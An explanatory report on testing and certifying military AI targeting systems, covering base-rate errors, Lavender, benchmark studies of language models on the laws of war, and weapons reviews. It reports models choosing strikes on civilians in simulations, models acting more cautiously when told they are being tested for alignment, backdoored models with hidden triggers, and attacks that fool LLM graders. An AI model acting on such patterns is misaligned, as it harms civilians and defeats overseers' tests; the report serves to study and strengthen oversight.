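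Carns's point about adversaries is harder to answer, but any government could make it about its rivals, and each one's preparations give the others a reason to hurry. Governments are also partly guessing about their rivals. Russia's Lancet drones are thought to attack autonomously, but the Financial Times reports that the level of human involvement is unclear. British restraint can't make Russia hold back, and the treaty talks in November produced no binding limits. Britain could still build an autonomous mode without using it routinely, and decide in advance who may switch it on, where, for how long and against which targets. Those limits would have to apply even if the enemy had none, because one side's violations don't release the other from the laws of war.

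## Can software apply the laws of war?

Limits on where and for how long a weapon may attack do not settle which people and objects in that area it may lawfully hit. For an engineer, distinction is a classification problem in which software sorts what it detects into lawful targets and everything else. A tester who knows the correct classifications can count the software's mistakes. Proportionality is harder to test because there is no list of correct answers to check the software against.

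### How a 90 percent accurate screen can be mostly wrong

Suppose a town of 100,000 people contains 2,000 fighters, and an army uses software to screen everyone in it. The software is right 90 percent of the time about fighters and 90 percent of the time about civilians:

| | Flagged as fighters | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Civilians | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
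| Total | 11,600 | 88,400 | 100,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 11,600 people on the list, about 16 percent, are fighters. An officer who knew only that the software was "90 percent accurate" would probably expect nine in ten people on the list to be fighters.

The list has so many errors because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1, so a tenth of the civilians is far more people than nine tenths of the fighters. Statisticians call the share of fighters in the population the base rate. Even software that was right 99 percent of the time about both groups would flag 980 civilians along with 1,980 fighters, so about a third of its list would be wrong. For nine in ten names to be correct, software that found 1,800 fighters could wrongly flag only 200 of the 98,000 civilians, or one in 490.

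The original software would do much better in trenches that held 950 soldiers and 50 civilians. It would flag 855 of the soldiers and 5 of the civilians. The reliability of a list therefore depends on where the army uses the software, even if the error rates stay the same.

A second check helps if it is independent of the first. Checking the 11,600 people flagged in the town against another source with the same 90 percent accuracy would leave 1,620 fighters and 980 civilians flagged, raising the share of fighters from 16 to 62 percent. But if both checks rely on the same phone records, they may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little.

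### What Lavender's 90 percent meant

Israel's military reportedly used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine and Local Call based their original investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender learned the characteristics of known operatives from photos, phone data and social connections, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At one point its list had as many as 37,000 names. The officers said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict who belongs to a group, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*.

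Lavender's list of 37,000 people is too short for the figure to mean that it was right about 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of civilians, like the software in the invented town. Gaza had more than two million people, so software that wrongly flagged a tenth of the civilians would have produced around 200,000 names. If the figure did mean this, and the list had the same make-up as the town's, about 31,000 of the 37,000 people would have been civilians.

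More likely, the figure is the share of people on the list who were correctly flagged. Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit arrived at it by checking a random sample of Lavender's predictions. If so, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were mistakes. The army approved extensive use of the system after this check, so it could have estimated how many mistakes to expect.

The true number may have been higher. Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers, who are normally civilians. If the checkers also counted such people as operatives, they would have marked some mistakes as correct. The result also applies only to the cut-off score in use when they took the sample, and a lower cut-off would probably have produced more false positives.

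Checking names would also miss later mistakes, because the army could track the wrong person even when the name on the list was right. An officer quoted by Common Dreams said most of Lavender's errors arose when a suspect had passed his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

### Recognising tanks and recognising people

Published figures for recognising objects are old and not very reassuring. According to Military Times, Bloomberg reported in 2024 on Pentagon data in which Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. It may well have improved since, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have released newer figures. In March 2026, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they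 are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open.

Matviyuk's estimate covers only missed targets, and an overall accuracy figure like the Pentagon's can mix misses with false positives. A commander can't tell from either number how many civilian vehicles the software would mark for attack.

The software's confidence scores can also mislead. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90 percent. Daniel Simpson, the general who described the test, said "It was confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A confidence score is useful only if it matches the software's accuracy, so that about 90 percent of the objects scored at 90 percent are identified correctly. Testers can check this, but they have to check it again when the terrain or the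 enemy's camouflage changes.

Unlike a tank's, a person's legal status can change within seconds, sometimes with little change in appearance:

- **Surrender.** Soldiers who clearly show that they intend to surrender, and stop fighting, are protected. They might raise their hands, wave a shirt or walk towards the enemy, which attackers also do. The software has to infer an intention, and some people fake it.
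- **Injury.** The protection for wounded soldiers doesn't cover one who keeps shooting. A soldier lying still behind a wall may be unconscious, asleep or taking aim, and on an infrared camera all three could look much the same.
- **Direct participation in fighting.** Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who fires a mortar at dawn is a lawful target while doing so, but may be a protected civilian again by noon. Lawyers disagree about where participation starts and ends, so the people who label the training data would disagree too.

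Past behaviour is a poor guide to whether someone or something is a lawful target, because that status can change quickly. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) points out that AI forecasts rest on what people did before, while the law requires an attacker to consider the circumstances at the time. Software might also overgeneralise from one example. If fighters unlawfully used an ambulance, it could start to treat all ambulances as military objectives. It could also flag someone for having gone to the same school as a fighter.

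Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on targeting, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Software can express doubt as a score, but no treaty specifies how low that score must be to permit an attack. Whoever sets the cut-off decides this for everyone the software later assesses. So even distinction, the more testable of the two rules, includes a legal judgement that people make when they configure the system.

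### Calculating harm and weighing it

Much of the work behind a proportionality decision is arithmetic. Suppose a rocket launcher is behind a bakery where twelve people are queuing. If a large bomb would give each of them a 50 percent chance of dying, and a small missile a 10 percent chance, the expected number of deaths is 6 for the bomb and 1.2 for the missile. Software can produce such estimates, and investigators could check them afterwards by counting the dead.

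Whether 1.2 expected deaths would be excessive depends on the advantage of destroying this launcher tonight, which has no natural unit, so the arithmetic doesn't settle the question. Software with a table of limits, like the one in Arkin's ethical governor, would always produce an answer. But whoever filled in the table would have made the moral judgement months earlier, without knowing whether this launcher had any rockets or how else the army could have dealt with it.

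Some researchers nevertheless put numbers on both military advantage and collateral damage. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a planning cell in which a person and an AI agent assess proportionality together, starting with competence scores of 0.50 and 0.40. The simulated military advantage depends partly on authority within the team, and under high uncertainty it falls below zero while collateral damage stays high. This may be a useful model of teamwork, but in law, military advantage is what the attack gains against the enemy and does not include how a planning cell divides its authority.

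Dorsey, who had already criticised casualty cutoffs, discusses the problem more fully in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), starting with the Vietnam War. The American military used a computerised survey, the Hamlet Evaluation System, to score how far the South Vietnamese government controlled each village. Officials manipulated some of the data, and the scores failed to capture what was happening on the ground. The underlying error, which critics named after the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, is to measure what is easy to measure and treat the rest as if it didn't matter. Dorsey thinks AI extends this habit to far more decisions, at much greater speed.

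On this account, numbers can take the place of judgement in several ways. Staff may overlook harm that the estimate leaves out, such as displacement, mental injury or a lost livelihood. A target may seem more valuable than it is because it ranks high on a list. Commanders may treat the harm they accepted in one strike as the starting point for the next.

Dorsey's most important point is that staff may judge proportionality too early. Proportionality applies only to the harm that remains after every feasible precaution, but staff who see an estimate of four deaths may ask whether four is acceptable before asking whether precautions could lower the number.

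The evidence for this account is mostly historical, supplemented by psychological research on how a first number sways later judgements. It includes no experiment comparing commanders' decisions with and without a software estimate. Counting can also protect civilians, as CNA's work in Afghanistan did. Dorsey accepts this use of numbers and wants armies to measure expected and actual harm the same way so they can learn from the difference. The objection is to letting a number determine what is excessive. The Pentagon had dropped casualty cutoffs from its doctrine by 2018.

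### Do language models follow the rules?

Language models can at least discuss considerations that can't be measured in units, and several teams have tested whether they respect the laws of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the easiest kind of test, an exam, with 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. The best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, answered 95.4 percent correctly, and the weakest listed scored 81.1 percent.

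One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm isn't excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly by identifying this rule, without assessing whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Other questions, including one about a general's financial disclosure form, have even less to do with targeting. A high score shows that a model can identify the rules. Applying them requires that ability but is much harder.

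Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which actions AI models choose in simulated crises. Each simulation involved six fictional countries over 14 turns, with the same model making decisions for all six. Each turn, a country chose up to three of 30 possible actions. Half were diplomacy, cyber operations and other measures short of a strike. The other 15 were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Another model summarised the events before the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

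All three models attacked civilian targets:

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

These strikes were a small share of the total, since six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation. But an officer who ordered a strike on a refugee camp once in 252 decisions would face trial. The models also chose around 15 to 17 dual-use strikes per simulation, some of which could be lawful. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian strike a casualty value based on three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped after one answer would have missed the worst behaviour. Region made little difference.

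The results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what would happen in a headquarters. Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The models also chose between labels such as "Civilian Hospital" and had no evidence to examine, so the simulations tested whether a model would attack an obviously protected place, but not whether it could recognise one from evidence.

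In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more realistic cases. They built 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, removed the names, and had nine models write a plan of action for each. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. Three military lawyers turned the law into checklists, which three language models used to mark the plans.

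Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92.0 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0 percent. The weakest of the three small models, which can run on a laptop, complied 31.0 percent of the time. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, more than any other kind. The large models mostly failed in subtle cases, while the small ones often approved attacks on hospitals without identifying the hospitals as protected. Having models reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, apparently because they were then more likely to mention the legal limits.

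The models' planning got much worse when information was unreliable. On a 0-to-1 scale of military quality, Claude's plans scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.52 after the researchers removed 60 percent of it, and 0.48 when 40 percent of it conflicted with other reports. The models rarely became more cautious or asked for clarification. They tended to choose one report and ignore the other, or to rely on simple facts such as troop numbers. They did worst with conflicting reports, and an army would be most tempted to rely on software when reports conflict and time is short.

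The compliance scores need some caution because all three models that marked the plans were among the nine being tested. In a check on 27 cases, models that used the lawyers' checklists agreed with human experts 89 percent of the time, but only 71 percent when they judged the law freely. So the models were much better at applying a legal judgement that lawyers had already broken into steps than at making one themselves. Dorsey would probably add that a checklist for proportionality has already replaced the judgement it is meant to test. *WARBENCH* also has no human baseline, so nobody can tell whether a staff officer would score above or below 92 percent.

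Models may also behave better when told they are being tested. For *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, how willing they would be to start a war in 32 situations. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with an extra sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 100, and it fell for every model.

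The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, whereas civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 with it. Starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target, so the size of the effect may differ for targeting. But a model could well respond to a scenario full of human shields and cultural sites as it would to an ethics test, and its compliance score might then be too high. Testers can measure this by running the same scenarios with and without such cues.

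### What results would settle it

Field trials could largely settle the dispute over distinction for vehicles and buildings. Software and analysts would watch the same live video, showing civilian lorries, decoys and camouflaged vehicles in realistic proportions, in good and bad weather. If, over enough trials to be statistically reliable, the software marked fewer civilian objects for attack than the analysts did while finding as many real targets, critics would have little reason to call it worse at this task.

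Software that identifies people as targets is hard to test because it is difficult to establish who those people really were. An army that says its target list was 90 percent correct has usually checked it against its own intelligence. A convincing test would compare the list with evidence the software never used, such as membership records captured later, and would count civilian members of an armed group as mistakes. Recognition of surrender and injury is easier to test because actors can stage both. They could surrender in dozens of ways, some of them faked, and a system that often failed to recognise a real surrender would be unfit to attack people unsupervised. A good result would be less conclusive than a bad one, since frightened soldiers may do things that no actor thought of.

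Software may help most with precautions, because it can quickly search through different weapons, angles and times of attack. Researchers could test this by replaying past strikes using only the information available at the time. If the software regularly found less harmful options that staff had missed, and experienced officers agreed that those options had been feasible, that would be strong evidence that it helps commanders meet their duty to take precautions.

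Investigators could test the factual half of a proportionality assessment by comparing the software's casualty estimates with independent counts after real strikes. To test the other half, the judgement itself, they would need a panel of commanders and military lawyers to judge the same cases separately, without seeing the software's answers. The software would fail if it disagreed with the panel members more than they disagreed with one another. However, if their answers ranged from "clearly lawful" to "clearly excessive", the software could pass with almost any answer. A pass would show that the software can imitate the panel's judgement, but the ICRC would still object because it holds that a person has to make the judgement.

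## What testing can prove about a military AI system

A field trial shows how software performed on the cases in the trial. An army that wants to use the software needs to know how it will perform later, on new targets, and may ask for a certificate of that future performance. Whether testing can support the certificate depends on what the certificate states.

### Reliable, lawful, humane

When a defence ministry certifies a program that finds rocket launchers in drone video, the ministry could be claiming that the program is reliable, that its use is lawful or that its use is humane.

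A program is reliable if it makes few enough mistakes in the conditions for which the ministry approved it. The evidence is a count of its mistakes in trials that resemble those conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that standards such as "as good as a human analyst" are ambiguous. The human could be the best analyst or an average one, and people vary a great deal. To use such a standard, the ministry would have to specify the analysts and their task before the trial.

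Whether the use of a military AI system is lawful depends mostly on the particular attack. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that it is rarely possible to tell from a system alone whether its use would be permissible, because context and limits on use matter more. The same accurate program could help one commander hit a launcher in an empty field and another hit one beside a crowded bakery. Reviewers can establish beforehand that a lawful use exists, but to judge an actual attack they need to know what the commander expected and which precautions were feasible. According to Lyngaas (2026) in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the law makes commanders responsible for these decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI.

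Showing that a military AI system is used humanely requires casualty counts if the claim is about deaths, or records of how people made decisions if the claim is about how much thought they gave them. Casualty counts should compare civilian deaths with and without the system over a whole campaign, because the system may also increase the number of strikes. An army could make this comparison by giving the system to some units months before others and letting outsiders count the dead in both areas. According to the guidebook, the Pentagon's ethical principles still lack well-established measures.

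### Verification, validation and operational testing

In *verification*, testers check that the developers built what they set out to build. For a vision model, they check that the training pictures are labeled correctly and that the model does well on pictures it didn't train on. In *validation*, they check whether the result suits the mission. A model trained on desert footage could pass verification and still fail validation for a war in a forest. *Accreditation* is an authority's approval of the system for a specific use.

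A model can be good at the wrong task because of how the army wrote the contract. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contractor earns more for catching every attack, the developers will make the detector very sensitive, and it may raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it. If a contract for targeting software had the same incentive, the software would mark more civilian lorries as targets.

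*Operational testing* puts the whole system into realistic conditions with the people who will use it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep a set of data that developers never see, so that they can't train the model to pass the test. The set must include unfamiliar scenes and allow for faulty inputs. Testers also act as the enemy, for instance by corrupting training data or trying to deceive the model. The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI, including language models like those in Maven.

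### How many clean trials are enough?

Ruling out a rare failure takes many successful trials. Let p be the program's true failure rate. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probability of failure in another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A program with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. By convention, testers who see 3,000 successes and no failures say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

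After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3. A hundred trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 3 percent. If failures occur, testers need more trials to support the same claim. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 4,700 trials if one fails, or about 6,300 if two fail.

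The longer test is fairer to good software. A program that fails only once in 10,000 times, ten times better than the standard, has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If testers run 6,300 trials and allow two failures, the same program passes about 97 percent of the time. But they have to choose the test in advance, because if they keep adding trials after each failure until the results meet the standard, a bad program has several chances to pass by luck.

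Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means about one error a day for an army that uses the program on 1,000 targets daily. At that rate, about 13 of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran would have been mistakes. The rate counts a mistake that destroys an empty shed the same as one that destroys a full school.

The certificate also has to state whether the error rate is a share of the targets on the list or of the civilian vehicles that pass the camera. One error in every 1,000 is a much stricter standard when applied to the list. On a road with 50,000 civilian vehicles a day, software allowed to wrongly mark one in every 1,000 of them could mark 50 a day, perhaps far more than the number of real launchers.

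An average failure rate doesn't show which conditions cause failures. With an aircraft, testers can try a few speeds and altitudes and assume that performance changes smoothly in between. They know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that for most machine learning, no theory predicts where the exceptions will be, and a tiny change in a picture can completely change the model's answer. Testers should therefore measure the worst case separately, using software that searches for inputs on which the model fails. This can find failures that random trials miss, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in use.

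Designers can reduce the danger by pairing the model with a simpler, more dependable program and a monitor that switches to it when the input looks unfamiliar. Testers then have to show that the monitor reacts in time and that the simpler program can perform the task.

### Why war breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases that come later. Suppose testers run 2,900 trials in clear weather and 100 in blowing dust, and the program succeeds in all of them. For that mix of weather, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. But the dust trials alone rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent. If the army then fights in dust half the time, the program could fail about 1.5 percent of the time, 15 times that bound, and still be consistent with the test results.

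Errors also come in clusters. Suppose the 3,000 trials are pictures taken from the video of 30 flights. Pictures from one flight share the same light and often the same vehicles, so the program may get all of them right or all of them wrong. In the extreme case, the test amounts to only 30 independent trials, which can rule out only failure rates above about 10 percent. In use, an average of one error a day could mean 30 errors on the day of a monthly dust storm and none on other days. A flaw in a model can also recur wherever the army uses it, whereas a careless officer's mistakes mostly stay in one headquarters.

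An enemy can turn a rare failure into a common one. Suppose the program misses tanks with a certain pattern of mud on the turret, and that pattern appears in only 1 in 10,000 test scenes. An enemy that discovers this can put the same pattern on every tank. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a worse possibility, in which someone has tampered with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary trials would reveal this only if a tester happened to include the trigger. Researchers have produced such behaviour in experiments, and it can survive attempts to find and remove it.

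The data can be wrong even if the model works perfectly. Software may match a building to its database entry without error, but the entry may be years old. The strike on the school in Minab reportedly resulted from an outdated entry.

Each time developers update the system, testers have to start counting trials again from zero. A team that can stage 50 separate scenes a day needs 60 days for 3,000 trials, so a developer who releases a new version every month will replace the program before the team finishes. The team can save time by replaying recorded scenes through each new version, which catches many faults. But if developers keep seeing the results, they will gradually fit the model to those scenes. Recordings also can't show how users will react to the new version.

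Testing gets harder when the system contains AI agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented test practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. Testers assume, for example, that they can specify the inputs in advance, and that old results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system. But an agent chooses some of its own inputs and may keep a memory. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent maintains a picture of the shipping in an area from one watch to the next. The relieving officer gets the agent's guesses mixed in with real sightings. The stored guesses also affect what the agent does next, but the version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

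Richard and colleagues infer these problems from how agents and test methods work, without testing them in experiments. Experiments they cite from other teams give some support. In one, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for either model alone. In another, changing an agent's account of its reasoning but not its actions raised the false-positive rate of the language model grading it by up to 90 percent. An army that uses one model to grade another therefore has to test the grader first.

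### Testing the analyst, the screen and the database

A program that does well on its own can still lead people into mistakes. If the screen shows the same yellow box around a vehicle whether the software's score is 60 or 99 percent, an analyst can't tell which boxes need a second look, however good the scores are. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires testers to find out whether users can predict what a system will do and whether they notice when it leaves the conditions it was built for.

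Testers have to test the software and the analysts who check it together, and count the errors that remain. Testing them separately and multiplying the results can give the wrong error rate. If software wrongly marks 1 in 100 civilian vehicles and analysts miss 1 in 10 of these errors, multiplying gives 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles still wrongly marked after review. That figure holds only if the software and the analysts don't tend to make the same mistakes and the analysts check as carefully as they do without the software.

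An army can test how often analysts catch an AI system's errors by planting errors in an exercise. The exercise should include tired staff at the end of a shift and as many targets an hour as the army expects in war. The planted errors have to be rare, because analysts will soon learn to look for them if they make up a tenth of the targets. The exercise therefore has to be long to include enough of them. Even if analysts catch 58 of 60 planted errors, they may still be missing about one error in ten, because the sample is small.

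Good results don't prove that a team of people and software worked well. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that testers check whether the team reached its decisions for valid reasons, since a lucky success may not happen again. Measures for this are still at an early stage. Richard and colleagues identify human supervision as the largest gap in the testing of agents, and argue that an operator's presence isn't evidence that anyone is exercising control.

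The database needs its own test. Staff could pick 300 entries at random and compare them with fresh pictures or local reports. Even if they found nothing out of date, up to 1 percent of all entries could still be out of date under the 3/n rule, which is 200 places in a database of 20,000.

### An assurance case for the desert

Testers can use an assurance case to connect these results to a decision about a particular use. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each step. American regulators of medical devices and road safety already encourage them, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). The main claim of an assurance case should be narrow. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, limits it to a system "operating within its defined scope".

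Imagine an army that wants to find armoured vehicles in a stretch of open desert where nobody lives. A drone films by day in clear weather. The software marks possible armoured vehicles, and an analyst looks at each one before passing it to the commander. The army claims that, in this use, the software and the analyst together will pass on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles they see. The table shows a short assurance case for this claim, with invented evidence, and what happens to each step if the army moves the system to a city:

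| Step | Evidence in the desert | In a city |
|---|---|---|
| The software works only in the approved area and conditions | It shut down in all 200 attempts to use it outside them | Holds, once engineers have set and tested new limits |
| The trials resemble the real use | Footage from the same desert in every season, including the lorries local people drive | Fails: the footage has no awnings, narrow streets or rows of parked cars |
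| Few civilian vehicles get through | None in 3,000 separate encounters | Fails: the desert encounters say little about the city |
| The analyst can catch the software's mistakes | Vehicles stay in full view for minutes; analysts caught 58 of 60 planted errors | Fails: buildings hide vehicles, and marks appear faster |
| Recognising the type of vehicle is enough to tell military from civilian | Only armies drive armoured vehicles there | Fails: banks also use armoured vehicles, and fighters drive ordinary cars |
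| The army will find out about its mistakes | A drone can film the wreck the same day | Weakens: rubble may hide what was hit |

The army could fix some of these steps with new footage, thousands of new encounters and new exercises with analysts. But better recognition can't fix the step about vehicle types, because a car carrying fighters may look exactly like one carrying a family. The army would have to limit the system's use, perhaps to tanks, or find other evidence about who is in the car.

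The argument for using the system in a city also has to cover harm to bystanders, which the desert argument could leave out because nobody lives in that stretch of desert. In a city, the commander has to estimate that harm for every strike, and evidence about how well the system recognises vehicles doesn't help with that.

Richard and colleagues recommend limits of this kind for AI agents, and compare them with the approved operating conditions for self-driving cars. A carmaker can list the roads, speeds and weather in which its car may drive itself. An army would find it harder to write such a list, because the enemy will try to create conditions that aren't on it.

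### Monitoring, retesting and withdrawal

The Department of Defense manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after deployment. A new model version or a new sensor is an obvious trigger. Armies should also retest when they move to a new region, when the season changes or when the enemy adopts new camouflage. A change in how often analysts reject the software's suggestions is also a warning sign. If rejections fall almost to zero, the software may have become excellent or the analysts may have stopped checking, so someone needs to plant a few errors to see whether the analysts catch them.

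A change in the rate of a rare failure takes a long time to detect. Suppose an army uses the software on 1,000 targets a day, and the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000. If investigators find every mistake, they should expect about 10 in ten days at the old rate and 20 at the new one. An alarm that goes off at 16 mistakes in ten days would detect the doubling about five times in six, and would give a false alarm in about one ten-day period in twenty. If investigators find only one mistake in ten, they need a hundred days of strikes to detect the doubling as reliably, and the American campaign in Iran lasted only 38 days.

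Investigators also need to know which strikes involved the software. According to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and said it couldn't determine whether AI had been involved. Without a record of the software's involvement, nobody can calculate its error rate in use.

Armies can watch for changes in the software's behaviour without waiting for mistakes. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and regularly running some of the same live data through both versions. A growing difference between their outputs would be a reason to retest, although it wouldn't show which version was right. The fixed copy matters because some automatic monitors keep adjusting their baseline for normal behaviour, so they may miss a slow decline. Richard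 and colleagues also want test evidence to have an expiry date and a named person or body to be responsible for the uncertainty that remains.

If the results are bad, the army has to be able to withdraw the software. The manual calls for ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. These have to work quickly. Hehir describes a US Navy test in which operators lost control of a drone boat for three minutes and it capsized a tugboat, whose captain had to be rescued.

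Software that gives advice is technically easier to withdraw, but withdrawing it may be harder for the organisation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to do the analysis themselves. If a headquarters now does with 20 people what once took 2,000, switching the software off would mean giving up most of its targeting. Commanders would therefore be under pressure to keep using a system they no longer trusted. A withdrawal plan has to include enough trained staff to continue the work without it, though more slowly.

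### What a certificate can establish

For the desert system, a careful certificate could state with 95 percent confidence that this version, used with this camera and trained analysts, passes on fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles by day in the approved area. It could also list the known weaknesses and expire at the end of June or at the next update, whichever came first. A commander would know where not to use the system, and investigators would have a definite limit to judge its use against.

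Certificates could cover more as testing methods improve. For example, researchers may develop good measures of how people and software work together, or find ways to test agents that keep a memory.

More trials can lower the upper bound on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. A certificate issued in January can't establish that an attack in June will be lawful, because that depends on facts that don't exist yet, such as who will be queuing outside the bakery and what else the commander could do about the launcher. It also can't guarantee that the officer on duty will think about the people in the queue. Its figures wouldn't answer Heyns's objection to letting a machine choose whom to attack.

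## Who reviews and certifies military AI today

No government is known to have published a certificate like the one for the desert system, but armed forces have legal reviews of new weapons, approvals by senior officials and internal rules for AI. Many of these checks start only when officials class something as a weapon, so software that recommends targets can reach a headquarters with much less scrutiny than a drone that attacks the same targets by itself.

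### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a country that studies, develops, buys or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 countries have joined the treaty, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel have not, although the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

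The treaty leaves the review procedure to each country. It names no reviewer, sets no testing standard and doesn't require anyone to publish the result. Only a minority of its members have publicly described a standing procedure. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre do the reviews.

Suppose the weapon is a drone that searches for rocket launchers and attacks them by itself. The lawyers check whether any treaty bans it outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider its normal, expected use, because someone could use almost any weapon unlawfully. They may approve the drone for use in open country but not in towns. To set that condition, they need to know how often it mistakes lorries for launchers in each place, so their review can't be much more reliable than the tests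 that measure this.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems, since the treaty doesn't define "means" or "methods" of warfare. "Means" usually refers to weapons and equipment for attacking, and "methods" to how forces use them. On a narrow reading, a program that only shows information to a person needs no review because it injures nobody. A broader reading treats a program that picks out buildings to attack as part of the method of attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways rely on the broader reading to argue that the Pentagon should make legal reviews of such software mandatory.

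The broad reading seems right for software that nominates or ranks targets, because a different version could lead the army to attack different places. It makes less sense for a program that schedules tanker aircraft. But even a mandatory review would probably block few programs, because reviewers would ask whether the software has a lawful use, and nearly all targeting software does. The benefit would come from the conditions reviewers attached and from making developers hand over their error rates.

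### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It requires two rounds of approval. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before forces field it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent, but can't waive the legal review.

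Developers have to show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) lists other protections, including limits on where the weapon can operate, a way to stop it and resistance to enemy tampering. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings are substantially different. Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including supervised guns that defend a ship or base against missiles, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

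As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, the directive doesn't cover decision-support systems. Suppose the Pentagon puts the same launcher-recognition model into a drone that attacks by itself and into a program that draws a box around the launcher and waits for an officer to tap the screen. The directive requires both rounds of senior approval for the drone but neither for the program, though the Pentagon's general testing rules for AI can still apply to the program.

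Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Congress gets a yearly report on approved weapons, but the public can't find out how many the reviewers rejected.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, which set the 90-day deadline for updating the directive, also ordered a review every year afterwards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The deadline passed in early September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report cited by the Russian-language outlet RTVI.

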